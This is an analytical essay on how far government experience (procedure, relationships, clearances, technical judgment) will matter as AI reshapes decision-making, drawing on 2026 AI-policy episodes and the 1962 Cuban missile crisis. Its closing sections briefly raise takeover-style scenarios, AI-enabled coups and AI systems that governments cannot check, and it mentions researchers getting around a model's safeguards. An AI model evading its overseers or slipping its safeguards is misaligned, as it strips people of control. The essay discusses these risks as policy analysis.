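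Working relationships and trust also take years to build, and an election can end many of them at once. Suppose an official knows 10 political appointees and 30 career civil servants well enough to call them in a crisis. If 6 percent of the civil servants leave each year, about 25 remain after three years. If a new president replaces all the appointees in that time, the official has 25 useful contacts instead of 40, and the lost contacts include those closest to the president. The losses can be larger. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025 alone. AI can't easily replace trust while people make the decisions, because a minister who must act on incomplete evidence wants advice from someone whose judgment she has seen before. But she may come to trust an AI system in the same way, and then call fewer people.

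A security clearance lets an official see secret information, and formal office gives them the authority to act on it. A top-secret clearance typically takes many months to get, and nobody can apply without an employer who needs them to have one. For about two years after the holder leaves that job, an agency can usually restore the clearance without starting again. A president can appoint someone to a senior post, or remove them, much faster. AI can't hold office under current law, so it can't directly replace an official's authority, but it could do all of the official's work except signing.

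Technical judgment is the ability to tell whether a claim about an AI system is true and how much it matters. It probably takes a few years to develop, while knowledge of any one model is out of date within months. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, made a similar point about regulation when he told Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, that the worst mistake would be to build rules on "a static set of knowledge". Some technical habits stay useful longer than facts about models. For example, an official in June needed to ask whether older models could produce the same exploit, which would be a good question about any model. AI systems can run most of the tests, but a government that relies on them needs someone who can judge whether to believe the results.

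### Who got the decisions in 2026

The Force is a useful test because Trump chose its members when AI had become a major political issue. Its chair, Jay Clayton, led the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from 2017 to 2020, and was later the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he is neither an AI researcher nor a technology executive. He had been director of national intelligence for two months when he became chair.

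There are three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission and used to be chief counsel to Senator Mitch McConnell. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, was an executive at Uber. Kupor runs the government's personnel office and helped build the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Law school is the one thing the four men's careers in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* have in common.

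The group also includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to the Hindustan Times. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as a member. The group's charter lists two outside participants, the investor David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice.

Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* he was comfortable that the group had "a lot of experience", according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026). The group does have a lot of experience in law, regulation and business. But all four leaders already held senior office when Trump appointed them, so he was drawing on people he had already put in charge. Their selection is weak evidence of whether a president would consult a mid-level official with five years at a safety agency.

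The committee assignments only partly match their leaders' experience. Ferguson leads the committee on law enforcement and Michael leads the one on incident reporting, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Kupor leads the committee on critical infrastructure, although he made his career in venture capital. Curi reports that Kupor planned to begin by asking the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries for their views, so much of the expertise he draws on would come from outside government.

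Sacks and Rice show that people can keep their influence after leaving office. Sacks was the White House's AI czar as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work a year, and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* says he left when that stint ran out. He now leads the Force's study of AI risks. Rice's last government job ended in January 2009, more than 17 years before her name appeared in the charter. But very few people gain such lasting influence, and Sacks's seems to come more from the president's trust than from long service.

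Clayton's background may also affect what the Force recommends. He has pointed to the SEC and the Federal Reserve as models for managing AI risk. Curi reports that officials expect outside audits and reports to company boards to have serious consequences under securities law. An official who knew securities law would therefore have been more useful in October than most people would have predicted a year earlier. But Trump announced the Accord, with its auditors and board committees, before he announced the Force, so we can't conclude that Clayton's experience led to that approach.

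### Who handled the June directive

Press accounts of the Fable 5 directive name a small group of people. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials on Thursday, June 11, that his researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. *Ett telefonsamtal från största investeraren utlöste Anthropics kris* (Colliander, 2026) relays *Fortune*'s finding that Jassy happened to have a call with the White House already scheduled. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays another account, in which the administration had asked Amazon for feedback.

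The next day Bessent, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and the national cyber director Sean Cairncross met other officials to decide what to do. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then had three calls with a group that included Bessent, Cairncross and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. 张's *Fable 5被封禁前24小时* gives the fullest list of names, adding Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, and three White House aides. Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO’s complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that Trump approved the controls despite reservations inside the White House.

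Most of the named officials were there because of their office. Kessler's earlier experience most clearly fitted the task, since he was a trade lawyer and had worked at Commerce in Trump's first term. Export controls were an unusual tool to use, and someone had to know that a private letter could impose them the same afternoon. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, mentions arms-trafficking rules and emergency economic powers as other authorities that might apply to AI, so a specialist might also have given the group other options.

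The record is less encouraging about technical judgment. Before the calls, officials did ask some experts at the National Security Agency to assess Amazon's finding. Those experts had the right clearances and worked at an agency the White House already relied on for secret assessments. They apparently had more influence than the Commerce Department's model testers, who vouched for Fable 5's safeguards after the recall.

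These accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, who tend to name senior people, so the fact that junior staff aren't mentioned doesn't show that they had no influence. Someone had to draft the letter and choose the legal argument. Still, Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticizes AI policy made by "a few actors taking action behind closed doors", and if that continues, most experienced officials won't take part in the decisions.

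### Whether the same institutions decide

Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether experience in today's institutions will stay relevant. Commerce issued the June directive and, according to Curi, manages voluntary reviews of new models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all gone through. Staff who test models there regularly take part in these reviews. But the Force is new and temporary, and Kupor has suggested that it might recommend dividing AI regulation among several agencies, so someone who joined an agency in 2024 to work on AI could find that the work has moved to another agency by 2027.

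Government offices also change names, which doesn't always mean much. In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon's main AI office had become the Super Intelligence Office, and that experts wanted it to publish as much about its work as it used to. If the same staff do the same work under the new name, their experience keeps its value. Outsiders, including people deciding whether to apply, can't easily tell whether that is the case.

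### Who advised Kennedy in 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is better documented because President Kennedy secretly recorded many of the meetings. On October 16, 1962, CIA specialists showed him aerial photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba. He asked how they knew what kind of missile it was, and they said they could tell from its length. When he asked whether it was ready to fire, one of them, Sidney Graybeal, told him it wasn't. Their judgment gave Kennedy time to consider alternatives to an immediate attack.

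During the Cuban missile crisis, Leonard Meeker, a State Department lawyer, proposed calling the blockade a "defensive quarantine" because international law could treat a blockade as an act of war. He also advised seeking approval from the Organization of American States, which gave it on October 23. Llewellyn Thompson, a diplomat for more than 30 years, had recently returned from Moscow, where he had come to know the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. When Kennedy doubted on October 27 that negotiation would remove the missiles, Thompson openly disagreed and said Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to claim he had saved Cuba. Kennedy then offered a promise not to invade, and the next day Khrushchev announced that he would remove the missiles.

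During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Kennedy consulted experienced people on technology, law and the Soviet Union, and some of them probably changed the outcome. He also consulted Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, who argued for an air strike but didn't persuade him. Congressional leaders had almost no influence, because Kennedy briefed them only about two hours before he announced the quarantine on television. Similarly, UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US* relays a report that several influential Republican senators didn't know about the Super Intelligence Force until Trump announced it.

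One crisis can't show that presidents usually consult experts. Two differences also make 1962 an optimistic comparison. Kennedy had six days to find good advisers before he went public, while the White House acted on Jassy's warning in about a day. The United States had also spent 17 years training people to understand its rivalry with the Soviet Union. Nobody has decades of experience with frontier AI, so a president can't choose advisers by their record as easily.

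### Four ways the decisions could be made

The value of each kind of experience depends on how the important decisions get made. The ratings below are rough judgments based on the evidence so far.

| Kind of experience | Slow legislation | Emergency executive orders | Companies settle matters first | AI systems do most governing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure and legal authority | High | High, for people officials can reach at once | Low, except in responding afterwards | Low, unless the law reserves decisions for people |
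| Relationships and trust | High, especially in Congress | Very high, but only with the few who decide | Some, if company staff share warnings | Depends on who commands the systems |
| Clearances and formal office | Low to moderate | Very high | Low | High if the office still has real authority, otherwise none |
| Technical judgment | Moderate | High if anyone asks | Moderate | High if people can still check the systems |

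Knowledge of procedure is worth most when governments act through slow legislation, because a proposal can fail at many points. Wiblin thinks that Congress could require companies to protect their models' weights from theft, and that measures such as whistleblower protections might attract large majorities in both parties. He also suggests adding measures to must-pass bills, which a president is reluctant to veto. A staff member who knows which committee controls such a bill and what its chair will accept could keep a provision in it. Security clearances matter less because much of the work is public. Technical judgment gets only a moderate rating because legislators have time to find experts, although a badly chosen definition could stay in the law for years.

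In an emergency, officials have no time to search for advisers. Anthropic's side says the White House gave it 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5. Officials call people they already know who are cleared to see the evidence, so relationships and clearances matter most. Legal knowledge also affects whether an order lasts. Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed in court, and a better legal adviser might have found him another way to prevent the strike. Experience in Congress is worth much less in an emergency than in slow legislation.

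If companies settle matters before governments do, officials spend their time finding out what happened and limiting the damage. In Australia, people who understood the Medicare portal had to confirm its flaw and take the portal offline, which required technical judgment but couldn't undo the break-in. Relationships with company staff might be more useful, because a private warning could let officials act before the company had settled the matter.

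The last column depends on arrangements nobody has made yet. In an automated economy, an AI system would answer questions about the regulations better than any official and might have written them. Legal knowledge would keep some value if people still had to decide cases about force or imprisonment. An office would be valuable only if its holder commanded the systems rather than just approving what they proposed. Technical judgment could become more important, because a government that can't check its AI systems can't know whether they follow its orders.

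### During the transition and afterwards

Government experience will probably be most valuable during the transition, while people still make the decisions and AI systems don't yet have access to everything officials know. But a beginner who starts in January 2027 and needs three years to become useful won't be ready until 2030. If Jack Clark's forecast for AI systems that build their own successors is right, the most important decisions will probably come before then, though other forecasts leave decades to prepare. Todd advised caution about long periods of training because of a similar concern about timing, so his advice supports entering government more than studying for years first.

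Even if the timing works, *AI 2027* gives a reason to doubt that government experience would be worth much. In that scenario, a small committee of company leaders and officials oversees the most advanced AI project, and most of the government learns little about it. An experienced civil servant outside the committee would have little more influence than any other citizen. Davidson and colleagues' work on AI-enabled coups implies a worse case, in which leaders replace the officials whose cooperation they used to need. Experience would then be worth little because leaders would no longer want people who might refuse to cooperate.

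McBride is more optimistic about officials. He thinks the open question is who will design the AI-enabled bureaucracies that replace today's. That gives experienced officials an important task during the transition, since someone has to decide which checks to keep when an agency automates, but the agency may not need those officials once the design is finished.

An official's work can also outlast the usefulness of her skills. Suppose that in 2028 she helps write a law requiring human officers to command armed police units. Ten years later, an AI system may draft laws far better than she can, so nobody hires her to write another. If the law is still in force and the officers still have real command, her experience still affects the outcome. To have this kind of effect, she only needs to do useful work once, before governments automate it.

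Practical skills can also remain useful because people hired later may not learn them. Someone who joins the benefits agency at 25 in 2027 could work there until the late 2060s. If AI takes over the decisions in 2035, she will have decided claims herself for eight years, and every later recruit will have learned by watching the system. For another 30 years, she could be one of the few people able to recognize a bad decision. But her skill will last only if the agency pays her to keep using it and to teach it to recruits.
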